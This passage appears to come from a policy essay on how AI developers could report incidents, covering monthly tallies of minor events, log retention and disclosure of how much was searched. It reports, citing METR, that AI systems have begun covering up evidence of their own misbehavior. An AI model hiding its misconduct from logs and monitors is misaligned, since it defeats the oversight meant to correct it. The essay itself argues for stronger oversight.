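The Forum warns that broad definitions will produce so many reports that serious ones get lost. It would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing instead of mandatory reporting. Its members would have to write the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Gailmard and colleagues, who have no such interest, reach much the same one.

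Before July, most of the evidence anyone had was early warning signs, and a voluntary channel would have received them only if someone at OpenAI had thought them worth sharing. The regular reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would be a middle course. Each developer could send one table a month with totals for minor events and the number of sessions searched. This wouldn't overwhelm anybody, and a sudden rise in minor events would give an office reason to ask for details.

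Companies could respond to any of these duties by keeping fewer logs or searching them less. A law could set minimum periods for keeping logs, but requiring companies to search them carefully is much harder. Outsiders' records provide some check, because a developer that reports nothing will look bad if websites keep finding its agents' labels in their logs. METR argued in October that companies should treat their logging and monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior.

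Companies could also publish how much they searched along with what they found. A report of no incidents is some evidence of safety if it follows a search as large as Anthropic's review of its old test sessions. If a developer reports no incidents without saying how much it searched, it may not have looked.
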